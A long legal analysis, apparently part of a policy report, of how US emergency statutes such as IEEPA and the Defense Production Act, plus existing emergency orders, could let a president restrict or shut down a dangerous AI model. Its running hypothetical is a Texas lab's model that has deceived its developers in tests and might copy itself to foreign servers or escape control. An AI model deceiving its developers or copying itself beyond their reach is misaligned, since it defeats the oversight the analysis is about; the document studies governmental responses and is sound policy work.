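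The president would first need a foreign threat. His lawyers could argue that foreign spies were trying to steal the model's weights, or that the model might copy itself to servers overseas. The company would answer that a danger does not have its source abroad merely because it could spread there. For a loss of control, the company's reading of the statute is more natural, but the argument about spies is stronger if there is evidence of an actual plot. Either way, a court might refuse to second-guess the president's declaration.

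The harder problem for the president is finding a foreign interest in the property. Large AI companies have foreign shareholders, customers and staff, and the statute refers to "any interest". In 2002 the federal appeals court in Chicago refused to lift a freeze on the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, a Muslim charity incorporated in Illinois. The charity argued that it owned the assets itself, but the court held that foreigners could still have an interest in them because the charity held them for the benefit of people abroad. A president's lawyers would argue that a company likewise holds its assets for the benefit of its shareholders, including foreign ones.

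The company would reply that a shareholder owns shares, and that the weights and servers belong to the company. If one foreign shareholder were enough for IEEPA to apply, the foreign-interest condition would exclude almost no large public company in America. The Treasury's usual practice supports the company, because the Treasury treats a business as blocked when sanctioned people own at least half of it. A small foreign stake would normally leave the business free to operate. The president could try to change that practice, since IEEPA allows him to issue regulations with new definitions, but a judge would not have to accept a definition that removed the statute's limits.

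The president has a firmer basis for a narrower order that covers only foreign customers. They have an interest in their own contracts, so he could probably make the company stop serving them. The company might object that the model's answers are exempt information, but the model writes most answers for one customer at a time, which makes them more like the custom-made material that the Treasury can regulate. This basis would not let the president cut off American customers, whose contracts may involve no foreigner.

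Of the three, foreign employees provide the weakest grounds for claiming a foreign interest in the model. An engineer from India who works on the model has an interest in her salary and perhaps her stock options, but she does not own the weights. Export law is more useful to the government here because showing controlled technology to a foreign employee can count as an export.

The government relied on export law in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered the American AI company Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners on short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Two weeks after the first order,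 the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5.

An order about foreigners had thus shut out Americans as well, without the government claiming power over purely American use. A president could try the same thing under IEEPA. One of the Commerce Department's legal difficulties was that, under its own advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, remote use of cloud software was not an export. A president using IEEPA would avoid that difficulty because the law requires a foreign interest rather than an export, and the foreign customer's contract could supply that interest.

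But this would work only until the company could check its customers' nationality. It could then comply with the order while switching the model back on for Americans, so in the emergency imagined here, the dangerous system would be running again in Texas.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), which rejected Trump's tariffs, the Supreme Court described IEEPA's verbs as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". The president could argue that this includes an American lab with customers abroad. The lab could answer that the phrase covers only control over that commerce, not the rest of the company's business. The Court was not deciding this question, but the lab's reading fits the statute better. An order to stop serving foreigners would have a good chance in court, but an order to shut down the model for Americans would probably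 fail.

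## The Defense Production Act: priority orders, subsidies, information and industry agreements

The Defense Production Act applies to American companies even when their business is entirely domestic. A president could use it against the Texas lab without a foreign threat or a foreign interest in the lab's property, and in most cases without declaring an emergency. Congress passed the act in September 1950 to supply the Korean War. Presidents have since used it to expand missile production and to speed up deliveries of baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Both uses were meant to increase supply. The act is much weaker as a tool for reducing it, which the government might want to do in an AI emergency.

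Each power in the act has its own condition, and the president or an official acting for him must find that it holds.

| Power | What the government can do | What it must find | Expires with the act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order (Title I) | Make a company fill a government order ahead of its other customers | The order is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense, and the company can fill it | Yes |
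| Allocation (Title I) | Direct how materials, services or facilities are distributed | The same need, plus scarcity if the order controls a material's general distribution to civilians | Yes |
| Financial help (Title III) | Lend, guarantee loans, buy or subsidize | The product or capability is essential to the national defense, along with other conditions that the president can often waive | Yes |
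| Demand for information (section 705) | Require records and reports | The information is necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the act | Yes |
| Voluntary agreement (section 708) | Sponsor an agreement among competitors | Conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs | No |

None of these findings mentions a national emergency, and the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* requires agencies to have rules for using Title I "under both emergency and nonemergency conditions". A declaration matters mainly for Title III, where it lifts some limits on spending.

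### What counts as national defense

The act defines "national defense" far more broadly than most people would. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the current definition covers military and energy production or construction, aid to foreign countries for their armed forces or critical infrastructure, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and "any directly related activity". It also includes "critical infrastructure protection and restoration" and emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster-relief law.

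Grabow complains that this definition keeps expanding. Congress did much of that expanding itself, adding emergency preparedness in 1994, critical infrastructure in 2003 and, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, homeland security in 2009.

Some AI projects easily fit the act's definition of national defense. A model that the Pentagon uses to plan operations is part of a military program, and a power plant built for a data center is energy production. If an AI system were attacking banks or power stations, an order to help defend them would count as protecting critical infrastructure. The act's statement of policy calls for programs that respond to "both domestic emergencies and international threats".

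The Texas model is a harder case, because it has deceived its developers in tests but has not yet attacked anything. The definition lists government programs and activities rather than dangers, so the president's lawyers would have to connect the order to a program, most plausibly one that protects infrastructure from AI attacks. That would not be difficult, and a judge would probably be reluctant to tell a president what national defense requires. The act's limits on what he can order are a bigger legal obstacle.

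### Priority orders and allocations

The government uses priority orders to buy things. If officials needed a lot of computing power to test a dangerous model, for example, they could place a priority order with a cloud provider, which would have to accept it and postpone work for other customers if necessary. The provider could not charge the government more than it charges for comparable orders or impose different terms.

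The Pentagon uses this power routinely. The *DPA Title I One Pager for Industry*, from the defense trade association NDIA, explains that military contracts carry one of two ratings, DO or DX, and that both take priority over commercial orders. The military has bought armored vehicles and surveillance aircraft this way. In 2026 the Pentagon also threatened to use the act against Anthropic.

Title I excludes employment contracts, so a president could make a lab supply a service but could not force a particular engineer to work on it. The president could ask for volunteers, since the act lets the government set up a reserve of industry executives it can call into service.

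An allocation is broader than a priority order because the government does not have to be the customer. The president can decide who gets materials, services and facilities, how much they get and on what conditions, if he thinks this necessary or appropriate for the national defense. He could, for example, tell a chip distributor to reserve half its stock for hospitals and power companies rebuilding their systems after an attack.

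Section 4511(b) of title 50 requires the president to make two findings before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. The second is that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without disrupting normal distribution enough to cause "appreciable hardship". The Congressional Research Service describes these findings as a condition for any use of Title I. The statute requires them only for control of the civilian market, however, so an order for one block of computing power would not need them.

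Presidents have not had to prove scarcity in any detail. In March 2020 President Donald Trump found in a single sentence that protective equipment, ventilators and other medical resources for COVID-19 met the test. He then let the Secretary of Health and Human Services add more items.

Advanced AI chips could plausibly meet the same test of being scarce and essential. Model weights fit it much less well, because anyone who has them can easily copy them. A president who wanted to use this power to limit how many people run a dangerous model would have to declare the model scarce and essential.

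### Ordering a company to stop

IEEPA lets a president "block", "nullify" and "prohibit", but Title I of the Defense Production Act contains none of those verbs. It lets the president prioritize some orders over others and allocate resources, and neither power is an obvious way to make a lab switch off its model. A priority order is especially unsuitable because it would require the company to deliver something the government had ordered.

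The best argument for a stop order relies on allocation. A data center is a facility and cloud computing is a service, so the president could allocate all of a data center's capacity to defense work, such as testing the dangerous model or protecting networks against it, leaving none for selling the model to the public. The Commerce Department's allocation regulations support this reading because they provide for directives that can make a company stop or reduce production of an item, or bar it from using particular materials, services or facilities.

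The scarcity finding might not be an obstacle either. Title I lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities", but section 4511(b) requires the finding only for control of a "material". A government lawyer could argue that the requirement does not apply to computing services. Trump was more cautious in his 2020 order, which treated services as part of the medical materials whose distribution it controlled.

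Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, offers some support for a broad reading of the act. Farber, a law professor, writes that the act seems to contemplate "fairly heavy-handed economic control" and jokes that a truly socialist president should read it carefully.

The lab would answer that to allocate something is to distribute it. Under this reading, the government can make a factory stop producing cars so that the steel can go into tanks, but an order that leaves servers idle distributes nothing. The history of section 4511(b) also helps the lab, because in 1953 Congress generally ended the use of these powers over the civilian market, except in shortages. A court might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges look for clear words from Congress before reading a statute to grant powers of vast economic or political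 significance. The word "allocate" does not clearly grant the power to close an AI company.

An order's chances in court would probably depend on what the government did with the computers. If it took over one data center for a few weeks and actually used it to test the model, the order would have a decent chance. A nationwide ban on training models above a certain size would probably fail, since it would free up computing power without assigning it to any defense task. An order to delete the model's weights would be even weaker because it wouldn't allocate anything.

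But the order might work before any judge ruled on it. Section 707 of the act protects a company from damages and penalties for "any act or failure to act" that results from obeying an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The government can also ask a court for an injunction against a company that disobeys. A cloud provider told to cut off a lab would have little reason to resist. The lab would have to sue, and its model would be offline in the meantime.

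### Paying companies

Title III lets the government lend companies money, guarantee their loans, buy their products, promise to buy them later and subsidize production. The government can also buy equipment and install it in private factories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*.

Before an AI emergency, a president could use Title III to pay for better-protected data centers or for manual controls that keep power stations running when their software fails. The money would be much less useful once a crisis had begun, because these projects take time to build. Title III would also be an awkward way to make a lab stop, since Congress wrote it to create and expand production.

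Purchases and subsidies fall under section 303. The president must normally determine that the product is essential to the national defense and that industry would not supply it in time without help. Spending more than $50 million on one shortfall requires an act of Congress. The president can waive these requirements during a national emergency, or if he determines that he must act to avert a shortfall that would severely impair national defense. Trump used the emergency waiver for medical supplies in March 2020, President Joe Biden waived the requirements for military supply chains in February 2023, and Trump waived them again in his energy determinations of April 2026.

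Congress still controls how much money is available. It has provided at least $13.1 billion for the act since fiscal year 2020, including $10 billion in a single pandemic law. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027 alone, mostly for chemicals, minerals, munitions and other military supplies. Presidents have considerable freedom to choose where the money goes, and the choice can be political. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported in October that the latest payment was for a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York.

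The government has recently used section 303 to buy shares as well. In July 2025 the mining company MP Materials announced that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its preferred stock, which was expected to make the Pentagon its largest shareholder. The act does not expressly authorize such investments. If they are lawful, a president could have the government buy shares in an AI company and press for safety measures as a shareholder, but only if the company agreed to sell.

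### Demanding information

Section 705 lets the president obtain information from "any person" when he thinks it necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the act. The section exists because the government cannot sensibly place priority orders or fill shortages unless it knows what companies can produce. In 2023 Biden used it to require reports from developers of very large AI models.

In an AI emergency, officials could use the Defense Production Act to ask which companies own the largest clusters of chips, which models are in training, what the safety tests found and who has copies of the weights. Unlike IEEPA, the Act would not require a foreign interest. The information would help with almost any other response, including orders under a different statute.

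The information the government collects must serve the purposes of the act. A lab might object that the government was collecting safety data to regulate AI, with no plan to buy, allocate or subsidize anything. The government could reply that it cannot judge the country's defense needs without knowing what the most capable models can do. That argument is reasonable for a model with military uses but weaker for a chatbot that writes advertising copy.

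The maximum fine for refusing to provide information is $10,000, which is negligible for a large AI company. An injunction would be more effective, because a company that ignored one would be defying a judge. The act also requires the government to keep most of the information confidential. That could make labs more willing to answer, but the public might learn little about how serious the emergency was.

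Section 705 gives the government no power to act on the answers. A company could report that its model had failed every safety test and lawfully keep running it.

### Agreeing to slow down

Companies competing to build the most capable AI may all want to slow down but fear that a rival will overtake them if they stop first. They could agree to slow down together, but antitrust law exists partly to prevent agreements among competitors to produce less.

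Section 708 lets the government bring companies together to write a voluntary agreement once the president finds that conditions "may pose a direct threat" to the national defense. A company that follows the agreement has a defense against federal and state antitrust claims. The word "may" makes this standard easy to meet, since the president does not have to find that a threat already exists.

Trump's finding of June 2026 concerned munitions. His memorandum (Federal Register, 2026) gives the reasons in one sentence, citing limited production capacity, fragile supply chains and other bottlenecks. It includes no figures and delegates arranging agreements to the defense secretary. Roque (2026), in *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*, reported that Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon's head of industrial policy, had been pushing for this for nine months.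 Cadenazzi said suppliers would be able to "communicate and work together, essentially collude".

A finding on AI could follow the same pattern:

> I find that conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense. Companies are training AI systems faster than anyone can test them, and a company that slows down alone risks losing its business to a competitor. I delegate to the Secretary of Commerce the authority to arrange voluntary agreements among these companies.

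The operative text of section 708 requires only that an agreement "help provide for the national defense", although the section's heading refers to expanding "production capacity and supply" and the munitions agreements are meant to increase production. An agreement to hold back a dangerous model could therefore qualify if it aimed to protect power stations and banks from that model. This makes section 708 a better legal basis for a slowdown than Title I.

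The labs might agree to cap the computing power used in a single training run, or to delay releasing a model until outside testers had examined it. They might also agree to all pause if any of them found signs that a model was escaping control.

The procedure has more checks than anything in Title I:

1. The official in charge, who must be Senate-confirmed, consults the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission at least ten days before approaching the companies. The Attorney General must also approve the approach.
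2. The official needs rules for making such agreements and must publish them at least 30 days before they take effect.
3. The government announces each drafting meeting seven days ahead, chairs it and keeps a full transcript. The public can attend unless the subject is one that the law allows agencies to discuss in private.
4. The official certifies that the finished agreement is necessary. The Attorney General must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve the same purpose.

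A department that had no rules in place would need well over a month. The process can move faster if the president personally determines that a particular agreement is needed because of an event that "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure". The official can then skip the ten-day consultation, and the government can publish the rules as soon as practicable. This exception would help after an AI attack on the power grid, but not with a model that had escaped its developer and had not yet damaged anything.

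The Attorney General's finding could be the hardest step for a slowdown. Sharing test results would restrict competition much less than capping everyone's training, so the Attorney General might insist that the labs try sharing results first. The labs would have to argue that this does not remove the pressure to keep up with competitors. But the president can fire the Attorney General, who would therefore be unlikely to block an agreement the president badly wanted.

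Even with approval, a company sued under antitrust law must prove that its conduct fell within the agreement and that the government was actively supervising it. The defense fails if the plaintiff shows that the company acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law. An agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it, and the government can end it at any time.

The main weakness of section 708 agreements is that they are voluntary. The companies that join must be reasonably representative of the industry, but a lab could stay out and use the pause to catch up. Foreign competitors could do the same.

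### The expiry date

Most of the act is temporary. Congress has renewed parts of it at least 53 times since 1950, sometimes for five or six years and sometimes for a few months. It has let them lapse at least twice in the past 40 years. One lapse ran from October 1990 to August 1991, which included all of the Gulf War.

The other lapse began in October 2025, during the government shutdown. On 12 November, Trump signed the spending law that ended it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026* (2025). For about six weeks, a president facing an AI emergency could not have used Title I, Title III or section 705.

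The November law revived the act only until 30 January 2026. In December 2025 Congress extended it to 30 September 2026 in the annual defense bill. The latest extension, to 11 December 2026, came in a stopgap spending law, H.R. 6500, which Trump signed on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). APPA, a trade association for public power utilities, noted that the new expiry date was a week before Congress was due to adjourn.

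No further extension appears to have become law by 5 December, six days before the act is due to expire. The stopgap also funds much of the government until the same date, so Congress will probably deal with both together. The two were also tied together in 2025, and the act lapsed when a dispute over spending delayed both.

Four sections never expire:

- Section 104 bars the government from using the act to impose wage or price controls without Congress's approval.
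- Section 707 protects companies that obey orders.
- Section 708 provides for voluntary agreements.
- Section 721 lets the president block certain foreign takeovers of American companies.

A 1975 energy law also preserves a power to allocate materials and equipment in order to maximize domestic energy supplies.

After a lapse, the president could still sponsor an agreement among AI labs to slow down, but could not place a new priority order for computing power or use section 705 to find out what the labs were training.

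### A bill to require an emergency first

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026, H.R. 7688, would extend the expiring powers until 30 September 2031 and make Title I harder to use. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 on 15 April. By mid-August, no senator had introduced a companion bill.

Under the bill, the president could use Title I only to address a national emergency he had declared, a natural disaster he had declared under the Stafford Act, or a public health emergency that the Secretary of Health and Human Services had determined. The secretary could therefore make the determination needed to use Title I in an epidemic, but only the president could make the declaration needed to use it for AI.

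The bill would make an AI emergency declaration matter much more. At present, a president can place a priority order with an AI company without declaring an emergency. Under the bill, he would first have to sign a proclamation like the four-sentence example above. This would hardly delay the order, but Congress could force a vote on the emergency, and the president would have to renew it every year.

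The restriction could also complicate ordinary military purchasing. The Pentagon gives its contracts priority in peacetime, and the bill seems to require it to connect each order to a declared emergency or disaster. With about fifty national emergencies in force, its lawyers could probably find one related closely enough to justify many of the orders. If they did so routinely, the condition would become another formality.

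The bill's other changes relevant to AI would restrict the government's powers in some ways and expand them in others. The bill would abolish the waivers that let presidents avoid the Title III spending limits, and would cap government shareholdings acquired under the act at just under 15 percent. It would raise the maximum fine for withholding information to $100,000 and stop the government from using section 705 to collect sensitive personal data, which might protect chatbot users. It would set up a subcommittee to study AI and other new technologies. It would also let the president waive "relevant regulations" to speed up the purchase of critical technologies, but it doesn't define which regulations are relevant.

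If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

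## Emergencies already declared around AI: foreign investment, energy and the power grid

Three national emergencies now in force have some connection to AI. President Joe Biden declared one in August 2023 over foreign progress in advanced technology. President Donald Trump declared the other two, one over energy in January 2025 and one over foreign-made grid equipment in August 2026. Government lawyers drafting a declaration of an AI emergency would probably start from these orders, because there are no closer precedents.

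| Executive order | What the president called an "unusual and extraordinary threat" | How the order mentions AI | Emergency statutes cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14105 (Biden, August 2023) | "advancement by countries of concern in sensitive technologies and products" | As one of three fields, with chips and quantum technology | NEA and IEEPA |
| 14156 (Trump, January 2025) | "insufficient energy production, transportation, refining, and generation" | Not by name | NEA |
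| 14420 (Trump, August 2026) | "the foreign supply of bulk-power system electric equipment" | As one reason the country depends more on electricity | NEA and IEEPA |

### Keeping American money out of Chinese AI

Biden's order restricts American investment in Chinese technology companies. In *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (Federal Register, 2023), he found that certain "countries of concern" had long-term strategies for putting advanced technology to military use and were removing the barriers between civilian and military industry. Progress in chips, quantum technology and AI could help them build more sophisticated weapons and break codes. Biden listed only China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as a country of concern.

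The order contains no figures, so it gives no estimate of how much American money had gone to Chinese AI labs, and it names no weapon that the money had helped to build. Biden was worried about more than the money, and stressed the other benefits that American investors bring, such as prestige, management advice, contacts with skilled people and easier access to further funding. Venture capital plausibly helps young companies in these ways, though the effect would be very hard to measure.

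Using IEEPA, Biden told the Treasury to write rules that ban Americans from making investments that pose a "particularly acute" threat and require them to report some others. The Treasury can subpoena records, force investors to undo banned deals, and exempt deals that serve the national interest. It can also require American companies to stop the foreign businesses they control from making banned investments.

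Biden had the Treasury take public comments before issuing its rules, which took effect in January 2025, almost 17 months after he declared the emergency. The consultation may well have improved the rules, but few people would call such a slow process an emergency response. Biden needed the declaration because IEEPA requires one.

The order easily meets IEEPA's conditions, because the threat comes from abroad and a Chinese lab has an interest in its own shares and contracts. Anyone who sued would have a much weaker case than TikTok had, and no one appears to have brought a major lawsuit against the order.

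Trump has renewed the emergency, most recently in a Federal Register notice dated 3 August 2026, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Advancement by Countries*, which repeats Biden's reasons almost word for word. The renewal came within weeks of the administration's threat to sanction the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, but Trump mentioned neither Moonshot nor AI in it, only "sensitive technologies and products". He also didn't say whether the threat behind the emergency had grown or shrunk since 2023.

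### An energy emergency that does not name AI

Trump declared the energy emergency on his first day back in office. He called the country's energy shortage an "unusual and extraordinary threat", a finding that IEEPA requires, but he cited only the NEA, which does not require it.

News reports often connect this emergency with AI. The Associated Press reported in *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (PBS News, 2026) that Trump had cited rising demand from AI and data centers. The order's text in the Federal Register mentions neither, referring only to the energy needed "to power the next generation of technology". Trump probably had AI in mind, since he wrote in April 2025, in the White House's *Reinvigorating America's Beautiful Clean Coal Industry and Amending Executive Order 14241*, that coal would be critical to meeting demand from new AI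 data centers.

The energy order contains little evidence. Trump blamed the Biden administration and state governments in the Northeast and on the West Coast for high prices and an unreliable grid, but he gave no figures for production, demand or prices. Fifteen states sued and pointed out in their complaint, reproduced in the Maryland Attorney General's *Washington v. Trump*, that American energy production was at an all-time high.

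There could still be a shortage despite record production if demand is growing faster. But Trump's definition of energy makes his case less convincing. It includes oil, gas, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal heat, hydropower and critical minerals, but not wind or solar. If his main concern were a shortage of electricity, he would have little reason to exclude two ways of generating it.

Most of the order told agencies to look for emergency shortcuts in existing laws and regulations. For example, they were to use the Army Corps of Engineers' emergency permit procedures and the emergency rules for reviewing harm to endangered species. They could also recommend using the Defense Production Act or eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public use. Trump formally invoked only one standby power, which was for military construction.

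The Army Corps then sped up its environmental review of the Line 5 tunnel in Michigan, according to ENR's *States' Suit Targets Trump 'Energy Emergency' Order That Fast Tracks Projects*. The tunnel would carry oil and natural gas liquids across the Straits of Mackinac and would do little to power data centers.

Trump renewed the emergency in January 2026. Diamond called the renewal unexplained, which is slightly unfair. In the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Energy* (2026), Trump again blamed state policies and warned that weak energy supplies risked "stalling technological innovation". He still gave no figures and did not mention AI by name.

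### How the energy emergency has fared in court

The fifteen states sued on 9 May 2025. According to Climate Case Chart's *Washington v. Trump*, they mainly claim that Trump's order exceeds his legal authority and that the agencies carried it out arbitrarily.

In March 2026, the Justice Department asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that the alleged harms were speculative and that the states could challenge individual permits instead. The states replied that this would force them to play "judicial whack-a-mole" (Farah, 2026, *Blue states urge court not to end lawsuit against Trump energy emergency*). At a hearing in October, the judge acknowledged the difficulty of a case about one directive that leads to "hundreds of agency decisions" (Law360, *States' Suit Over Trump Energy EO Sparks Broader Questions*).

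The government's approach would let the judge avoid deciding whether there was an emergency. It would also help the government in practice, because some projects might be under way before anyone could challenge their permits. An AI emergency could raise the same problem. If a president told every agency to use whatever emergency powers it had, an AI company might have to fight separate orders from several departments.

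The administration lost a case over a different statute, the Federal Power Act. The Energy Department had used the act to keep J.H. Campbell, a 64-year-old coal plant in Michigan, open after its planned retirement in May 2025. On 11 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled unanimously that the department had exceeded its authority. Judge Cornelia Pillard called the emergency power "a narrow, last-resort backstop", according to PBS News. She wrote that the department could use it only when immediate action had to come from the department rather than the states.

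The department replied that its emergency orders for coal plants had prevented blackouts and probably saved hundreds of lives. It noted that Campbell had run every day from 21 January to 1 February 2026, during severe winter storms. Those storms came about eight months after the plant's planned retirement, so they are weak evidence that an emergency existed in May 2025.

The ruling does not directly threaten Trump's energy declaration, because the NEA sets no comparable test. But it is an exception to judges' general reluctance to question emergencies. When Congress has described the situation in which an official may use an emergency power, a court can check whether that situation exists. If Congress wrote such a description for AI, companies could use it to challenge an emergency finding.

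### Five determinations under the Defense Production Act

On 20 April 2026 Trump used the energy emergency to support five determinations under the subsidy powers in Title III of the DPA. They cover oil, natural gas, grid equipment, large-scale energy infrastructure, and coal together with "baseload" power (from plants that can run around the clock).

Only the coal determination mentions AI. In the Federal Register's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), Trump wrote that the country needed coal power for military bases, industry and the "high-energy demands of emerging technologies, such as artificial intelligence". The infrastructure determination may matter more to AI companies, however. It covers engineering, site preparation, permitting and early financing, and Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic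 Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* suggests that it could support construction broadly, not only particular kinds of equipment.

In each determination, Trump found that the resource was essential to national defense, that industry would not supply it in time without help, and that Title III was the best way to pay for it. Oddly, he then waived the section 303 requirements that call for these findings.

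The waiver lets the Energy Department make each award without making separate findings, analyzing the market, or notifying Congress under section 303 and waiting, according to Akin Gump's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department of Energy Action* (2026). The department must still follow other laws that require notice or approval. The determinations provide no money of their own and do not oblige any company to do anything.

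Trump based the waiver on both permitted grounds, the national emergency and a shortfall that threatened national defense. If a court or Congress ended the energy emergency, his lawyers could argue that the waiver was still valid because of the shortfall.

The White House gave a more practical reason for the determinations. According to an official cited in *Trump invokes war powers to juice fossil energy, grid* (Northey and Marshall, 2026), the Energy Department needed the determinations in order to spend money from the Republicans' 2025 budget law. That law set aside $1 billion for purchases under the DPA, with no further instructions.

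By late October the department had announced up to $425 million for 13 coal plants and up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in Oakland, California, according to Roll Call. It had also announced up to $50 million for transmission lines in Virginia and West Virginia, and $42 million for the gas pipeline to New York. The total is as much as $592 million, about 84 percent of it for coal. The president would normally need an act of Congress to go above $50 million, and the coal plants alone could receive more than eight times that amount.

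Some of this spending could help power data centers. The transmission project, for example, should add about 290 megawatts of capacity. The export terminal is harder to connect with AI, since its purpose is to send coal abroad.

Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the determinations an "unprecedented abuse" of the DPA. "Unprecedented" is too strong, because Biden had used the same act to promote clean energy. But Slocum's complaint that Trump was using emergency powers to favor particular fuels is well supported by where the money went.

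### Foreign equipment in the grid

In Executive Order 14420, Trump found that foreign governments could sabotage the American power grid through equipment built abroad, or cut off the supply of that equipment. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the order as a significant expansion of his 2020 order on the same subject.

AI is part of why Trump thought the danger had grown. He wrote that the spread of data centers, AI, advanced manufacturing and defense production had made the country more dependent on electricity. An attack on the grid would therefore do more damage than before. That reasoning is sound, but it does not show that an attack is likely.

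Trump wrote that foreign equipment "might have digital backdoors" that would let another country access it remotely, but he described no case in which anyone had found or used one. The government may have had classified evidence, but readers of the order cannot tell.

The order, as published by the White House, bans a purchase or installation only if the energy secretary determines that the equipment comes from a company linked to a hostile foreign country or other "Covered Foreign Entity" and that the deal poses an undue or unacceptable risk. King & Spalding's *President Declares National Emergency to Secure U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026) lists China, Iran and Russia among the countries affected. The secretary can also make owners isolate, disconnect or replace equipment they installed before the order, but he must first consider whether this would endanger the power supply and whether secure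 replacements are available.

The energy secretary has until 24 December 2026 to publish any rules needed to carry out the order. But once he has made the determinations, the ban can apply to any deal begun after 26 August. A utility that ordered Chinese batteries in September could find out in January that it is not allowed to install them.

That uncertainty can delay a project even if the government never bans anything. In September, Martucci (2026) reported in *Trump grid order likely to cause energy storage delays, cancellations* that the research firm BloombergNEF expected the order to delay or cancel energy storage projects. Trabish (2026) reported in *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* that industry representatives welcomed the goal of protecting the grid but objected that the restrictions depend on where equipment comes from rather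 than on what it can do.

Their objection is strongest for simple equipment, such as a capacitor with no software, which could not give a foreign government access to the grid the way an internet-connected battery controller could. The order covers both kinds, but the secretary can treat them differently, because he must find a risk before banning a deal and can approve equipment in advance. The order also covers the danger that a foreign supplier might stop deliveries, which applies to simple parts too.

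Trump's two energy-related emergencies therefore conflict to some extent. He declared one because the country had too little power. The other, which he justified partly by the growth of AI, could slow the construction of power projects and make it harder to supply AI with electricity. King & Spalding advises companies building power supplies for data centers to check all of their equipment. The April determination on grid equipment could eventually ease the conflict by helping American factories make more transformers and circuit breakers.

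### Is AI the danger in any of these orders?

Biden came closest to treating AI itself as a danger, because he was worried about what AI systems could do. But his emergency order treated them as a threat only when China had them. It restricted American investment in Chinese AI and did not control how American companies build or test their own systems.

In his energy and grid orders, Trump treated AI as a source of electricity demand. He cited the large amount of power data centers need as a reason to build more power plants and protect the grid, but did not address whether any AI system was safe.

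A president who wanted to act against the dangerous model in Texas would get little help from these emergencies. Biden's emergency covers American investment in foreign companies. The grid order might let the energy secretary disconnect Chinese equipment at a power station that supplies the lab. But if the president's real purpose was to shut down the model, he would break IEEPA's rule against using its powers for a threat unrelated to the declared emergency. The energy emergency is more flexible because it doesn't depend on IEEPA. A president could try naming additional statutes under it, but none of the standby powers clearly lets him shut down an American model.

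The powers available to presidents probably explain much of what they have chosen to find. Biden wanted to control investment, which IEEPA allowed if the threat was foreign, and he found a foreign threat. Trump wanted to spend money on energy. Title III let him do so if there was a shortfall in something essential to national defense, and he found five such shortfalls. Their findings may all have been sincere, but a president has little reason to formally find that AI systems themselves are dangerous if no statute would then give him a useful power. The lack of such a finding is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous any president believes AI to be.

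Presidents also made these findings without waiting for a disaster. Biden acted on what Chinese technology might make possible, and Trump on what foreign equipment might contain. Test results showing that a model deceives its developers would be more specific evidence than anything in the three orders, so the orders are a useful precedent for a president who wants to act before an AI system causes harm. But because they rest on possible harms and little specific evidence, they could also make it easier for a president to invent an AI emergency.

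The energy findings could make a shutdown harder to defend in court. Trump has formally described coal power as essential to national defense, partly because AI needs electricity. A lab fighting an order to close its data center could quote that determination and ask why the government was now treating its model as a threat. The government could answer that AI in general may be valuable even if one model is dangerous, and a judge would probably accept that. The answer would be much less convincing if the president had ordered every frontier lab to stop.

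## Presidential oversight of AI models: the 2023 reporting rule and the 2026 vetting order

Two presidents have tried to assess frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, before their public release. Neither asked Congress for a new law or declared an emergency over AI. In October 2023 President Joe Biden required developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. In June 2026 President Donald Trump invited developers to give the government early access to their models. The text of Trump's order is much weaker than that of Biden's, but officials have gained more control over releases since Trump signed it.

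| | Biden's reporting rule (2023) | Trump's vetting order (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Statute cited as authority | Defense Production Act | None |
| What brings a model in | The amount of computing used to train it | Its hacking ability, measured by a classified test |
| Who decides | The developer could work it out from a published number | The director of the National Security Agency |
| What the government gets | Reports and test results | Access to the model for up to 30 days |
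| Mandatory? | Yes | No, according to its text |
| What followed | A proposed Commerce Department rule, then revocation in January 2025 | An unpublished framework, completed by August 2026 |

### Biden's reporting rule

Executive Order 14110's reporting rule applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). No publicly known model had used that much computing at the time. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data such as gene sequences. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters.

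A developer above the threshold had to tell the Commerce Department what it was training or planned to train, who held the model's weights, how it protected them and how the model had performed in safety tests. The department did not receive the model itself and could not use the order to delay a release.

Biden relied on the information power in the Defense Production Act. For a separate provision on foreign customers of American cloud companies, he used IEEPA and an emergency that President Barack Obama had declared in 2015 over cyberattacks.

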